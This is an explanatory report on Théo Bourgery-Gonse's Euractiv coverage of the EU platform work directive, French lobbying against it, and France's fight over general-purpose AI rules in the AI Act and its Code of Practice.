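# Théo Bourgery-Gonse's Euractiv reporting on France and EU technology law

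## Théo Bourgery-Gonse's career and published work

Théo Bourgery-Gonse is a journalist who covered European Union technology law and French politics for Euractiv, a news organisation that specialises in EU affairs. Their traceable work there runs from November 2022 to September 2024, but exact employment dates have not surfaced, so this is a minimum span. They have since gone freelance. On X they now describe themselves as an independent reporter based in Tbilisi, Georgia, and they cover Georgia and the South Caucasus for the French public broadcasters RFI, France 24 and France Culture, and for Mediapart, a subscriber-funded French investigative news site.

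### Euractiv and its technology team

Christophe Leclercq founded Euractiv in 1999, and the Belgian publishing group Mediahuis has owned it since 2023. Its readers are mostly people with a professional stake in EU decisions, such as officials, members of the European Parliament, lobbyists, campaigners and reporters. Euractiv promises in its editorial standards to cover policy "upstream of decisions", which in practice means while governments and institutions are still negotiating a text. A typical story is therefore about a draft or a closed meeting of diplomats, and it makes little sense unless the reader knows what stage the law has reached.

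Luca Bertuzzi ran the technology coverage for much of this time. He oversaw four reporters in Brussels, Paris and Berlin, according to *Luca Bertuzzi*, his staff biography at his later employer, the regulatory news service MLex. The biography does not name the reporters. Bourgery-Gonse may have held the Paris post, since he covered French subjects, but this is a guess.

### The two laws

One of the two EU laws that matter for this period of Bourgery-Gonse's career is the platform work directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, which concerns people who work through apps such as Uber or Deliveroo. It requires every member state to create a presumption of employment, which treats these workers as employees unless the platform proves otherwise. According to Pape's (2022) briefing for the European Parliament's research service, *Improving the working conditions of platform workers*, it also contains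 the first EU rules on algorithmic management, the use of automated systems to assign, monitor, pay, discipline or dismiss workers.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The lawyers Samman and De Vanssay (2024), in *What to take away from the European law on artificial intelligence*, describe a risk-based approach that bans a few uses outright and puts heavier duties on uses that could do more harm. The law has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products.

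### Signed work

Three items can be attributed to Bourgery-Gonse reliably enough to use here. The list is certainly incomplete, since a reporter on a daily news site writes far more than this in two years.

- **November 2022: a thread on Twitter, now X.** Its subject is the platform work directive, which national governments were then struggling to agree on.
- **Spring 2023: "What's changing for platform workers in the EU?"** In this Euractiv podcast, Evi Kiorri and Bourgery-Gonse discuss whether platform workers are independent or employed, and what the directive would do about it.
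- **September 2024: a report on Stéphane Séjourné.** President Emmanuel Macron had just chosen Séjourné to replace Thierry Breton as France's member of the European Commission.

The podcast seems to date from between February and May 2023, judging by its position in a list of recommended audio on PubAffairs Bruxelles, a website about EU affairs. The list gives no date for the podcast but appears to run from newest to oldest. Just above it is an episode on the first five years of the EU's data protection law, an anniversary that fell in May 2023. A little below it is an episode on a telecoms recommendation that the Commission had recently put forward as part of a February 2023 package. The list also spells his name "Theo", without the accent, which may matter when searching by byline.

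In the same list, Bertuzzi is named on the episodes about computing power for AI, the sovereign cloud and telecoms, and Bourgery-Gonse on the one about platform work. The team may have divided its subjects this way, but a handful of podcasts is thin evidence for that, and it doesn't show that Bourgery-Gonse did not cover AI.

### The search for signed work on AI

A search for articles on AI with Bourgery-Gonse's confirmed byline found none on four subjects that a reporter on French technology policy would have had trouble avoiding in 2023: the AI Act, the French data protection authority (the CNIL), video surveillance at the 2024 Paris Olympics, and Mistral, the French company that builds general-purpose models. This is weak evidence that no such articles exist, because they would be in Euractiv's own archive, which could not be searched by author.

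Either Bourgery-Gonse or Bertuzzi might have written Euractiv's report on the CNIL's AI action plan, and a rewritten version in Technology Times, a Pakistani outlet, does not name the author. The CNIL published the plan on 16 May 2023, with particular attention to generative systems such as ChatGPT. It planned guidance on transparency, bias and the scraping of public data for training, and was already running a project for suppliers of "enhanced video surveillance" connected with the Olympics. It presented the work as preparation for the AI Act, and an anonymous source told Euractiv that the authority was positioning itself to lead enforcement of the Act in France. The story touches on three of the four subjects, all but Mistral.

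Attribution is uncertain even for stories on platform work, a subject that clearly interests Bourgery-Gonse. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2024), which collects news about companies' conduct, reposted part of a Euractiv story of 24 April 2024 called "Gig-gling at last: EU adopts gig work directive", crediting only Euractiv. Its page *EU countries adopt platform work directive* (2024) reposts part of "At long last, EU countries adopt the platform work directive", from 11 March 2024, and credits Euractiv and Fabien Cazenave of the newspaper *Ouest-France*. Both stories are evidence of what Euractiv reported, but without the original bylines they should not be listed as Bourgery-Gonse's work.

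Bourgery-Gonse could be confused with Théophane Hartmann, another Euractiv reporter with a similar first name who covered neighbouring subjects. According to VivaTech's *Théophane Hartmann*, a speaker profile from the Paris technology fair, Hartmann joined Euractiv in May 2023 and worked from Brussels on EU technology policy, including digital infrastructure, connectivity and space. The CNIL story appeared that same month. Someone who remembers only "Théo at Euractiv" from a later date could mean either reporter, so confirming who wrote an article requires the surname on the original or a post in which the reporter shares the piece as their own.

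### How an EU law is made

Most EU laws pass through the same stages, and Euractiv's reporting follows them. The dates for the two laws run close together.

| Stage | Platform work directive | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission proposal | December 2021 | April 2021 |
| Council position | 12 June 2023 | 6 December 2022 |
| Parliament position | February 2023 | June 2023 |
| Provisional deal | 13 December 2023, then a new one on 8 February 2024 | 8 December 2023 |
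| Parliament's final vote | 24 April 2024 | 13 March 2024 |
| Council's final vote | 14 October 2024 | 21 May 2024 |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments negotiate and vote, can then rewrite it, but they must eventually agree on identical wording.

Inside the Council, national officials work through the draft before it reaches Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU. A different government takes the Council's presidency every six months, chairs most of these meetings and writes the compromise texts. Agence Europe's *Digital Platform Workers Directive, Czech Presidency of EU Council launches final attempts* describes one day of this process, 7 December 2022. The ambassadors met in the morning, and during the day the Commission supplied a slightly reworded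 text. It clarified the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of a law, but did not change the operative rules. The governments still did not agree, and they needed another six months to settle a common position, known in EU jargon as a "general approach". As the trade union confederation CESI pointed out in *EU rules on platform work*, that agreement allows the Council to start negotiating with the Parliament.

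The Parliament prepares its own position in committee, where one member, the rapporteur, leads the work on the text. Negotiators for the three institutions then settle the final wording in closed meetings called trilogues. They can start far apart. *‘Macron is poisoning an entire continent’*, a December 2023 article from Brave New Europe, a site that campaigns on the side of gig workers, reports that the Parliament had wanted a general presumption of employment for platform workers, while the Council wanted the presumption to apply only where a worker's situation met three out of seven criteria. The negotiators settled on two out of five, according to the European Parliament's press release *Platform work*.

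A trilogue deal is provisional because the negotiators' institutions still have to approve it. In the Council, approval usually requires a qualified majority of at least 55% of member states (15 of the 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts toward neither total, so it has much the same effect as a vote against.

The platform work deal failed this test nine days after the negotiators announced it. On 22 December 2023 twelve governments, including France's, told the other ambassadors that they opposed it, and Germany abstained. That left at most 14 states in favour, one too few. Brave New Europe, relying on Euractiv, reported that these states held 47% of the population and that no vote went ahead. The 47% is probably too high. The site first counted seven opposing states and later corrected the number to twelve, and by the population figures of the time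 the remaining 14 states held nearer 38%. Neither share was enough for the deal to pass. As the correction illustrates, reporters are not in the room for these meetings and rely on diplomats, whose counts may differ.

Negotiators tried again and reached a looser agreement in February 2024. The European Parliament's *Provisional deal on first EU-wide rules for platform workers* describes a presumption that applies when the facts indicate "control and direction", with no numbered test. Governments rejected this text too, then accepted it on 11 March. Jacqueson and Barrio (2024) call the reversal a surprise and attribute it to Greece and Estonia, which stopped abstaining and voted in favour.

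Greece and Estonia, two fairly small countries, could decide the matter because of the EU's voting rules. France and Germany, the only governments still withholding support, together have about 34% of the EU's population, so the other 25 states had about 66%, just over the threshold. Without Greece and Estonia, the figure would have been about 63%. The EU treaties also require at least four governments for a blocking minority, and France, Germany, Greece and Estonia made exactly four. Either Greece or Estonia could therefore have ended the blockade alone, even though Estonia has only about 0.3% of the EU's people.

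After a political agreement of this kind, the remaining votes are normally formalities, although they can take months. The Parliament approved the directive on 24 April 2024 and in September issued a corrigendum, a corrected version of the text it had adopted. According to a Council of the EU document (2024), the law would be adopted in the Parliament's wording once the Council approved the Parliament's position. The Council did so on 14 October, seven months after the deciding vote.

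The AI Act got through the same stage more easily. According to the law firm Gide (2024), the ambassadors unanimously approved the December 2023 deal on 2 February 2024. Their approval followed a hard dispute over general-purpose models, in which France took a leading part.

The platform work directive and the AI Act also take effect differently. A directive sets results that each country must achieve through its own laws, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to do that for platform work. Much therefore depends on national parliaments, so France's choices matter again at this stage. A regulation such as the AI Act applies directly, without national laws, although its duties start in stages. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and its first bans applied from 2 February 2025. Five days before the bans applied, Euronews reported that the EU had not yet issued guidance on exactly what they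 covered. The European Commission has since opened an online help desk for the Act, with guidelines and a list of the national authorities responsible for it.

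## Reporting on France and the platform work directive, 2022–2024

Bourgery-Gonse's byline is easiest to find on coverage of the platform work directive. Besides the thread and the podcast, their byline is on at least two Euractiv articles about the directive, one on French lobbying and one on a European Parliament hearing. Euractiv published the hearing article on 26 October 2022, so their traceable work there starts slightly before the November thread.

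Governments argued mainly over the presumption of employment. The chapter on algorithmic management caused less disagreement, even though it also protects workers who really are self-employed and so covers more people.

### The presumption of employment

Platforms' contracts usually describe their workers as self-employed, which can leave those workers without a minimum wage, limits on working time or full social security. A worker can challenge this status in court, but the platform holds most of the evidence about how it runs the work. The presumption of employment is meant to correct this by shifting the burden of proof to the platform. Negotiators argued for two years about which facts should trigger it.

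The Commission's 2021 proposal required any two of five:

- the platform sets pay, or caps it
- it supervises the work electronically
- it limits the worker's freedom to choose hours, refuse tasks or send a substitute
- it imposes rules on appearance or conduct
- it limits work for other clients

For example, an app might fix a courier's fee for each delivery and suspend the courier's account after they turn down several orders one evening. The fixed fee meets the criterion on pay. Suspension is not a criterion, but if the app suspends couriers for refusing orders, they are not really free to refuse them, which meets a second criterion.

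In *Connecting the dots between the Platform Work Directive and the existing EU social acquis*, Durri (2025) traces how the test changed between versions, which also changed the courier's position.

| Version | Test | The courier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission, December 2021 | Two of five criteria | Presumed an employee |
| Parliament, February 2023 | No criteria | Presumed an employee |
| Council, June 2023 | Three of seven criteria | Needs one more fact, such as GPS tracking |
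| Provisional deal, December 2023 | Two of five criteria, reworded | Presumed an employee |
| Final directive, 2024 | Facts that indicate control and direction | Probably presumed an employee, but national law matters |

The Council's test was not harder for everyone, because it reached seven criteria by splitting up the Commission's five. A platform that restricted both workers' choice of hours and their freedom to refuse tasks met two of the Council's criteria but only one of the Commission's.

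Even under the final directive, the presumption does not automatically make a courier an employee. The courier must still bring a case and show signs of control, and the platform can then rebut the presumption. Belgium already had a similar presumption for transport and logistics. Durri describes how Deliveroo couriers relied on it, lost before a Brussels tribunal in December 2021, and won only on appeal two years later.

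### Algorithmic management

The courier also wants the account back, and the rules on that apply whether or not the courier is an employee. The Commission's proposal covered automated systems that affect workers' earnings, their access to assignments and, in words that CESI quotes, the "restriction, suspension or termination of their account". The final directive goes further on suspensions by requiring a human to make the decision. The platform must give written reasons and answer any request for a review within two weeks.

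The chapter regulates the pay algorithm less strictly. The platform must tell the courier what its automated systems do and which factors they take into account, and the courier can contest significant decisions, but the chapter doesn't set pay rates for deliveries. Only couriers with employee status are entitled to a minimum wage. Durri points out that the health and safety rules for automated systems also apply only to employees.

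### The lobbying article

Bourgery-Gonse's *How France lobbied against Commission’s proposal on platform workers’ rights* opens by reporting that France "heavily lobbied" the Commission and favoured the platforms' position, which raised "more concerns of collusion" between French decision-makers and industry lobbyists. These claims are based on documents Euractiv had obtained.

A newsletter from the Gig Economy Project, Brave New Europe's network for gig workers, probably describes the same documents. It says that Euractiv revealed a note on 5 September 2022 from France's Secretariat General for European Affairs, the office that coordinates French positions in EU negotiations. In the note, the office sought weaker criteria for the presumption, to "avoid risks to our legislation and platforms’ economic model". France also hoped that Sweden, which would take over the Council presidency in January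 2023, would help slow the law down.

The newsletter names neither the article nor its author. It also places the note in negotiations over the criteria, whereas the headline is about lobbying the Commission, so these could be separate stories. But the country, subject and news organisation all match, so a single story seems more likely.

If so, the documents support the first part of the article well, because the government's own note named the platforms' business model as something to protect. Other evidence supports it too. Agence Europe's *Proposals envisaged by European Commission on directive concerning platform workers* cites several sources who said in late November 2021, before the proposal was published, that France disliked both the presumption and the reversed burden of proof. In April 2023 Lora Verheecke, who investigates corporate lobbying for two campaigning organisations,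 told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that France's position was "assez proche" (fairly close) to that of Uber and other platform lobbies (Assemblée nationale, *Commission d’enquête relative aux révélations des Uber files*, 2023).

The documents are much weaker evidence of collusion. A government can share a company's aims without coordinating with it, and the note mentions risks to French legislation as well as to the platforms. Better evidence would be a shared draft, or a record of officials and lobbyists agreeing on a position. Euractiv later reported something closer to this in Estonia, where the ride-hailing company Bolt offered in October 2023 to draft a letter against the directive on the government's behalf. Bolt's contact in the government was an official who used to work for the company. Nothing quoted from the French note is comparable. Bourgery-Gonse's phrase "concerns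 of collusion" is a weaker claim than collusion, though a hurried reader could miss the difference.

The word "more" presumably refers to the Uber Files, 124,000 internal company documents from 2013 to 2017 that journalists began publishing in July 2022. The inquiry's rapporteur, Danielle Simonnet, said they revealed 17 significant exchanges between Uber executives and Emmanuel Macron, then economy minister, or his staff, none of which appeared in his official diary. That history makes the suspicion understandable, but it is not evidence about the directive, because the files end four years before the Commission proposed it.

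The stronger case for publishing the note is that France's position was hard to find out. Simonnet told the same hearing that she had asked the labour minister, Olivier Dussopt, what France was defending in the Council and got no answer. Euractiv had reported the gist months before she learned the position, which happened only when the inquiry questioned the secretary general for European affairs, whose office had written the note.

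Bourgery-Gonse's *Uber Files whistleblower wants ambitious EU law for the ‘powerless’* (2022) reports what Mark MacGann, the former Uber lobbyist who leaked the files, told members of the European Parliament. He said the company had paid academics to work with skewed data, which left out the time between rides and so made drivers' earnings look close to the minimum wage. He wanted a presumption of employment, with the burden of proof on platforms because they could afford the cost. Bourgery-Gonse also gives Uber's response at some length. Its EU policy lead, Zuzana Púčiková, said that the company had changed and supported better conditions, but warned against reclassifying people who mostly did not want to be employees. Brahim Ben Ali, a former driver, criticised the directive for being made without workers having a say.

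### France's case

The French government set out its position publicly on 12 June 2023, in the Council of the EU's *Statement by France on the proposal for a Directive* (2023). France said it protects everyone who does platform work, whatever their status, through national legislation and collective bargaining. It accepted a presumption of employment in principle, provided the presumption did not cover genuinely self-employed people and the procedure for triggering it was clear and predictable. France did not object in the statement to the chapter on algorithmic management.

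The most consequential passage is about France's argument that only measures a platform imposes unilaterally should count towards the criteria, not contract terms whose sole purpose is to comply with the law or a collective agreement. If the courier's app pays exactly the minimum rate in a French collective agreement, the fixed fee would no longer count as control under France's reading. The courier would then meet only one criterion, when the Council required three.

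There is a reasonable argument for this rule. If every protection a platform agrees to makes it look more like an employer, platforms have a reason to agree to none. But the rule would also let a platform avoid the presumption of employment through bargaining, so a lot depends on how good the bargaining is.

France had been building this system for some years. Its highest court, the Cour de cassation, recognised Uber drivers as employees in 2020, but according to *New Forms of Work and Platform Work* (2024), a European Training Foundation case study, France kept trying to improve protection without changing anyone's employment status. The government told the Assemblée nationale in a written answer that ride-hailing platforms and drivers' organisations had signed the sector's first agreement, which set a minimum of €7.65 net per ride. That was more than the €6 Uber had wanted, according to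 EUobserver's *How France subverts collective bargaining to favour Big Tech platforms*, which also reports that Paris hoped to avoid the directive through such bargaining.

Couriers benefited less from it. CoopCycle's *Uberisation and presumption of employment*, an open letter from a federation of delivery cooperatives, says that fewer than 2% of delivery workers voted in the elections for their representatives. The resulting agreement guaranteed €11.75 an hour, but only for time spent delivering. A courier who waits half an hour for every hour of deliveries is guaranteed about €7.80 for each hour on the job. MacGann described the same gap between hourly pay with and without waiting time in Uber's earnings data.

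The two sides also disagree about what workers want. Púčiková said that most do not want reclassification, while CoopCycle says that 84% of the 700 couriers it surveyed would like to be employees. Neither claim is strong evidence, because Uber has an obvious interest in its own answer and CoopCycle found its respondents in courier support centres, where unhappy couriers are more likely to go.

### From the failed compromise to the final vote

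Bourgery-Gonse's November 2022 thread covered a compromise that had failed in Coreper, the ambassadors' committee. Ministers were due to settle the Council's position on 8 December but did not. The podcast with Evi Kiorri probably came out during the long lull that followed, which may be why it explains the basic question of employment status rather than following a particular draft.

*Gig economy*, a copy of Euractiv's topic page, is the best guide to its coverage from June 2023 onward, but it gives only headlines and summaries, without bylines. Bourgery-Gonse may well have written some of the stories described below, but the page doesn't show whether they did.

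Labour ministers agreed on the Council's position on 12 June 2023, after what Euractiv called months of "complete freeze". French officials may have counted on Sweden to stall the law, and most of the Swedish presidency did pass without progress, but the deal came less than three weeks before it ended. France got a higher threshold than the Commission had proposed and attached its statement on how to read it. In July, Euractiv reported that the Commission would try to bring the final text closer to its own proposal and expected most of the resistance to come from governments.

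The December deal, which returned to two criteria out of five, was therefore a defeat for France. The day before the ambassadors met, the Parliament's lead negotiator, Elisabetta Gualmini, appealed to France in particular not to "kill social Europe", according to Agence Europe's *Elisabetta Gualmini calls on Member States, particularly France, to support agreement* (2023). France, Sweden and the other governments that blocked the text on 22 December objected that it had moved too far from their June position.

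In January 2024 Belgium took over the presidency and wanted to start again from the December deal, but Paris wanted a broader rewrite. Within weeks Euractiv had obtained a Belgian draft that moved towards France's position by restoring provisions Paris cared about. Another round of talks with the Parliament then failed. "Better no deal than a bad deal," sources told Euractiv, which also reported that the directive might be split in two.

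Belgium's next draft weakened the presumption considerably, and the February deal dropped the numbered test. These changes should have suited France, which wanted to keep its national model, but it still withheld its support, and the deal failed on 16 February.

French politicians disagreed about why. A report for the Assemblée nationale in early 2024 blamed the government for the deadlock and accused it of trying to replace the presumption with a social dialogue that the platforms dominate. Left-wing senators wrote in a Sénat resolution that the criteria had been removed at France's request, and that France then used the resulting legal uncertainty as a pretext for abstaining. This partisan account is hard to reconcile with the June statement, in which France asked for clear and predictable triggers, unless France had decided by the winter that having no common test was better than having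 one it disliked.

France circulated further changes on 8 March, the day ambassadors were due to consider the deal again. These do not seem to have been adopted, because in a note of the same date, *Proposition de directive du Parlement européen et du Conseil relative à l'amélioration* (2024), the Council of the EU sent ministers the text that negotiators had already provisionally agreed. Ministers approved the directive three days later without France's support. In April the Parliament voted 554 to 56 for the text, which Euractiv called "watered-down".

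French resistance had ended by the Council's final vote in October. According to the blog post *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026), no government voted against the directive and only Germany abstained, so France must have voted in favour.

France lost the vote in March but had already secured much of what it wanted. Crespy, Kenn and colleagues (2025), in *The EU compromise machine and the politicisation of social policy*, describe how the presumption of employment began as an EU-wide rule that governments "eventually nationalized". France must have a presumption, but French law will largely determine how it works.

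How much freedom this leaves member states is disputed. Durri thinks they have a lot of leeway and expects the rules to differ from country to country. An article in Social Europe's series *Platform work directive delivering rights for all* argues that member states are not allowed to bring back a numbered test as a hurdle, because the directive says that the presumption must make reclassification easier. That is a good argument from the text. The article's other argument, that France would not have resisted a directive that let it restore the criteria, is weaker because governments oppose laws for many reasons.

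### The missed deadline

France missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for transposing the directive into national law. Its labour minister, Jean-Pierre Farandou, had said in September that it would. He added that France would struggle to finish even before the presidential term ends in May 2027, according to *Travailleurs des plateformes* (2026), an AFP report published by Boursorama.

The government started late, commissioning a report on how to transpose the directive only in February 2026. The report arrived on 2 November, a month before the deadline. According to *Travailleurs des plateformes*, on the government's public information site Vie publique, it recommends new rights and more transparency about the algorithms that match workers with jobs. The page attributes the likely delay partly to parliament's autumn budget debates, but these are only a partial explanation because the directive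 had been in force since December 2024. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, described the French legislation as still being drafted.

France was among the many EU countries that missed the deadline to implement the directive. Only four met it, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. They appear to be Italy, Slovakia, Lithuania and Estonia, based on the tags on Haász's (2026) *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, a Hungarian report on the same news.

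The delay matters to couriers in France because a directive does not normally bind a private company until national law puts it into effect. Couriers can still go to court, as the Uber drivers did. But French law presumes that people registered as self-employed are not employees, so for now couriers start with the burden of proof that the directive was supposed to shift to the platform.

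## France and general-purpose AI: what was reported and by whom

Luca Bertuzzi wrote Euractiv's main reports on France's fight over general-purpose AI in late 2023 and later covered the subject for MLex. Bourgery-Gonse's only confirmed article on any part of this story is from September 2024, when France replaced its European commissioner.

### The dispute over foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal would regulate AI mainly according to its use. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, would face stricter rules than a spam filter. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, fit this approach poorly because its underlying model can do both jobs and many others. In June 2023 the Parliament responded by adding duties for the developers of "foundation models", as negotiators then called general-purpose models. Within weeks, about 150 European companies objected in their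 *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* that the Parliament's text would heavily regulate these models "regardless of their use cases".

By late October, negotiators were converging on a compromise that reserved the strictest duties for the most powerful models. The compromise collapsed on 10 November, when Bertuzzi reported for Euractiv that large member states, including France, had asked negotiators to drop this approach, and that the Parliament's representatives had walked out of a meeting.

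France, Germany and Italy then put their alternative in a joint paper, which Bertuzzi also reported. ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* dates the paper to 20 November, though Reuters and Euractiv had described it the weekend before. The three governments wanted "mandatory self regulation" through codes of conduct. Every developer would have to publish a model card, a technical description of what its model can do and where it fails. They proposed no penalties at first, but governments could add them later if developers kept breaking the rules.

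### The arguments on each side

Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, has given one of the fullest defences of the French position. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. According to the French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he told an inquiry under oath that the law should regulate uses of the technology rather than the technology itself. He said that no law regulates hammers, but hitting someone with a hammer is illegal. In his view, it makes no sense to apply the same rules to a powerful model whether it is used to study clouds for the weather service, help a laboratory develop medicines or recommend cat videos.

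The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where it strikes. She was referring to the algorithms that choose what people see on platforms, but her objection also applies to general-purpose models. A hammer's owner can see roughly what it will do, but a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data or correct the model's faults.

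Supporters of duties on developers rely on this difference. They compare a foundation model to a wholesale component in telecoms that many retail services depend on, as the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* describes. If the law regulates only the final product, the small company selling the recruitment tool must answer for defects that only the model's developer can find. Sparing Mistral could then shift costs to other European start-ups. A Euronews opinion article (2023) adds that harm from unregulated models would make the public distrust AI and so hurt the European industry that France wanted to protect.

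France's other argument was about industrial policy. American companies dominated the market, and France feared that compliance costs would be harder on a newcomer such as Mistral than on Google. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also wanted lawmakers to focus on how others use models, according to the profile *Mistral AI*. His position is a good argument against putting heavy duties on every developer, but it is weaker for the most capable models, because some dangers, such as help with a cyberattack, are not tied to any product that a regulator could inspect.

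### Mistral's influence on the government

The extent of Mistral's influence on France's position is disputed. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an article critical of the companies' campaign, describes O as a key figure in pushing the government to oppose rules on foundation models. On 20 December 2023, the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly told the government that O and Mistral had influenced its position to weaken the law. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, answered that the government had listened to all sides and followed only the general interest. PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government’s Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023) reports this exchange, crediting Euractiv but not naming the reporter.

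Morin-Desailly also raised O's financial interest. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that France's public ethics authority had barred O from lobbying former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. The restrictions were to last three years, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. His Mistral shares had still reportedly earned him 23 million euros. Barrot responded that the authority is responsible for preventing conflicts of interest, which did not settle whether O had one.

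O and Mensch both sat on the government's advisory committee on generative AI, so Mistral had formal access to ministers during the negotiations. That is stronger evidence of access than anything quoted from the French note on platform work. But Google and Meta had seats too, and access does not prove that Mistral changed the government's position. France already had its own reasons to want a national AI company.

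O told the inquiry that his views had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota) since he was a minister. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes him from those years as saying "we need more regulation", which seems to contradict this claim unless he meant stricter rules on uses and platforms. At the hearing he supported tough rules on AI for children, even though they would burden his new company, which makes educational products. This is evidence that he was sincere, but he still had a conflict of interest in 2023.

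The argument about European independence weakened somewhat in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that Mistral was negotiating the deal while lobbying to soften the Act.

### The December compromise and the computing threshold

Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8–9 December 2023, after almost six months of talks by the count in Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023). The final Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models:

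- **All models.** Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk.
- **Models with systemic risk.** Developers must also test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

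A model falls into the second group by default if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform. A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 6.3 × 10^24, just under the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the total is 3.6 × 10^25, and the stricter duties apply.

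O wrongly told the inquiry that a company must request authorisation once its model passes the threshold. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks, and it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as how many businesses use it. O had said he would accept strong duties for companies with very many users, so the law already contains part of what he wanted. His weather example is also less of a problem than it sounds, because a model that only forecasts weather is not general-purpose.

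He has a better point about compute, which measures how much work went into a model and is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. But a developer can calculate it before release, when nobody yet knows how people will use the model. The threshold was also too high to catch most small companies. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 29 days to reach it, and at $2 an hour per chip, the rental alone would cost about $14 million. O expects powerful models to become easier to train, though, and a fixed threshold would then apply to more and more companies.

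On 11 December, three days after the deal, Macron criticised it in a speech in Toulouse. The Financial Times reported his warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer invented or produced. For some weeks it was unclear whether France would accept the text. The ambassadors' vote on 2 February 2024 ended fears that France, Germany and Italy would block it, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

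Later accounts disagree about how well France did. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that France "almost sank" the Act, while GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* describes an unsuccessful attempt to weaken it. "Unsuccessful" is too strong, because although France did not get self-regulation, most developers ended up with lighter duties than the Parliament had wanted, and open-source developers got an exemption that suited Mistral, which released some of its models openly.

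### Bourgery-Gonse's report on Séjourné

On 16 September 2024, Bourgery-Gonse reported that Séjourné, the outgoing foreign minister, would replace Breton, who had resigned that morning. In his resignation letter, Breton accused Commission president Ursula von der Leyen of asking France to withdraw his name in return for a more influential portfolio.

Rose and Foo (2024) gave a similar account for Reuters, reporting that France dropped Breton, who had clashed with von der Leyen in public, in exchange for a large portfolio. Their source said Macron had negotiated a strengthened post covering industry and the internal market. Macron's office told Eunews (2024) that he had always sought a key portfolio focused on "industrial and technological sovereignty and European competitiveness".

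Séjourné got most of this, becoming executive vice-president for prosperity and industrial strategy, a more senior rank than Breton had held. But the European Commission's list of portfolios gives "Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy" to Henna Virkkunen of Finland. Breton had been responsible for both industry and digital policy. Virkkunen took over digital policy, including the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.

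IP Quarterly's *Von der Leyen's College Coup* treats the change as a loss for France and quotes a Commission staffer who predicted that von der Leyen would "eat him for lunch". The loss is less clear for AI. When Breton left, France lost a powerful commissioner, but he had not reliably taken its side on general-purpose models. Commissioners are supposed to act independently of their governments, and Breton had championed the AI Act deal that Macron attacked.

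### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties for general-purpose models only briefly. For example, a developer must assess systemic risks, but the law does not describe an adequate assessment. The Code of Practice supplies this kind of detail. Thirteen independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and the AI Office organised the process. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups could comment.

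The finished Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a standard form for documenting a model. Under the copyright chapter, developers promise to respect machine-readable signals that website owners use to refuse data collection, and to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works. These two chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for models with systemic risk and covers testing, safeguards, protection against theft and incident reporting.

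The treatment of large-scale discrimination shows how the safety chapter changed during drafting.

| Version | Date | Large-scale discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Still on the list |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Optional to assess |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not among the four risks that they must always assess |

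Those four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

France intervened between the second and third drafts of the Code. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported for MLex on 24 January, in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, that the government wanted the Commission to update the computing threshold by 2 August, when the duties would start. The request concerned the Act, but it mattered for the Code because the threshold largely determines who needs the safety chapter. If the Commission had raised it to 10^26, the model with 400 billion parameters in the example above would have avoided the stricter duties.

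In the same document, France asked for the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, to be extended to the whole AI value chain. Most of the companies under that law are American. France wanted lighter or at least newer rules on models and tougher rules on the dominant companies, which fits its aim of helping European challengers. A review also had a technical justification, because developers were learning to get more capability from the same amount of training, but this could justify lowering the threshold as easily as raising it. The threshold was still 10^25 when the duties took effect.

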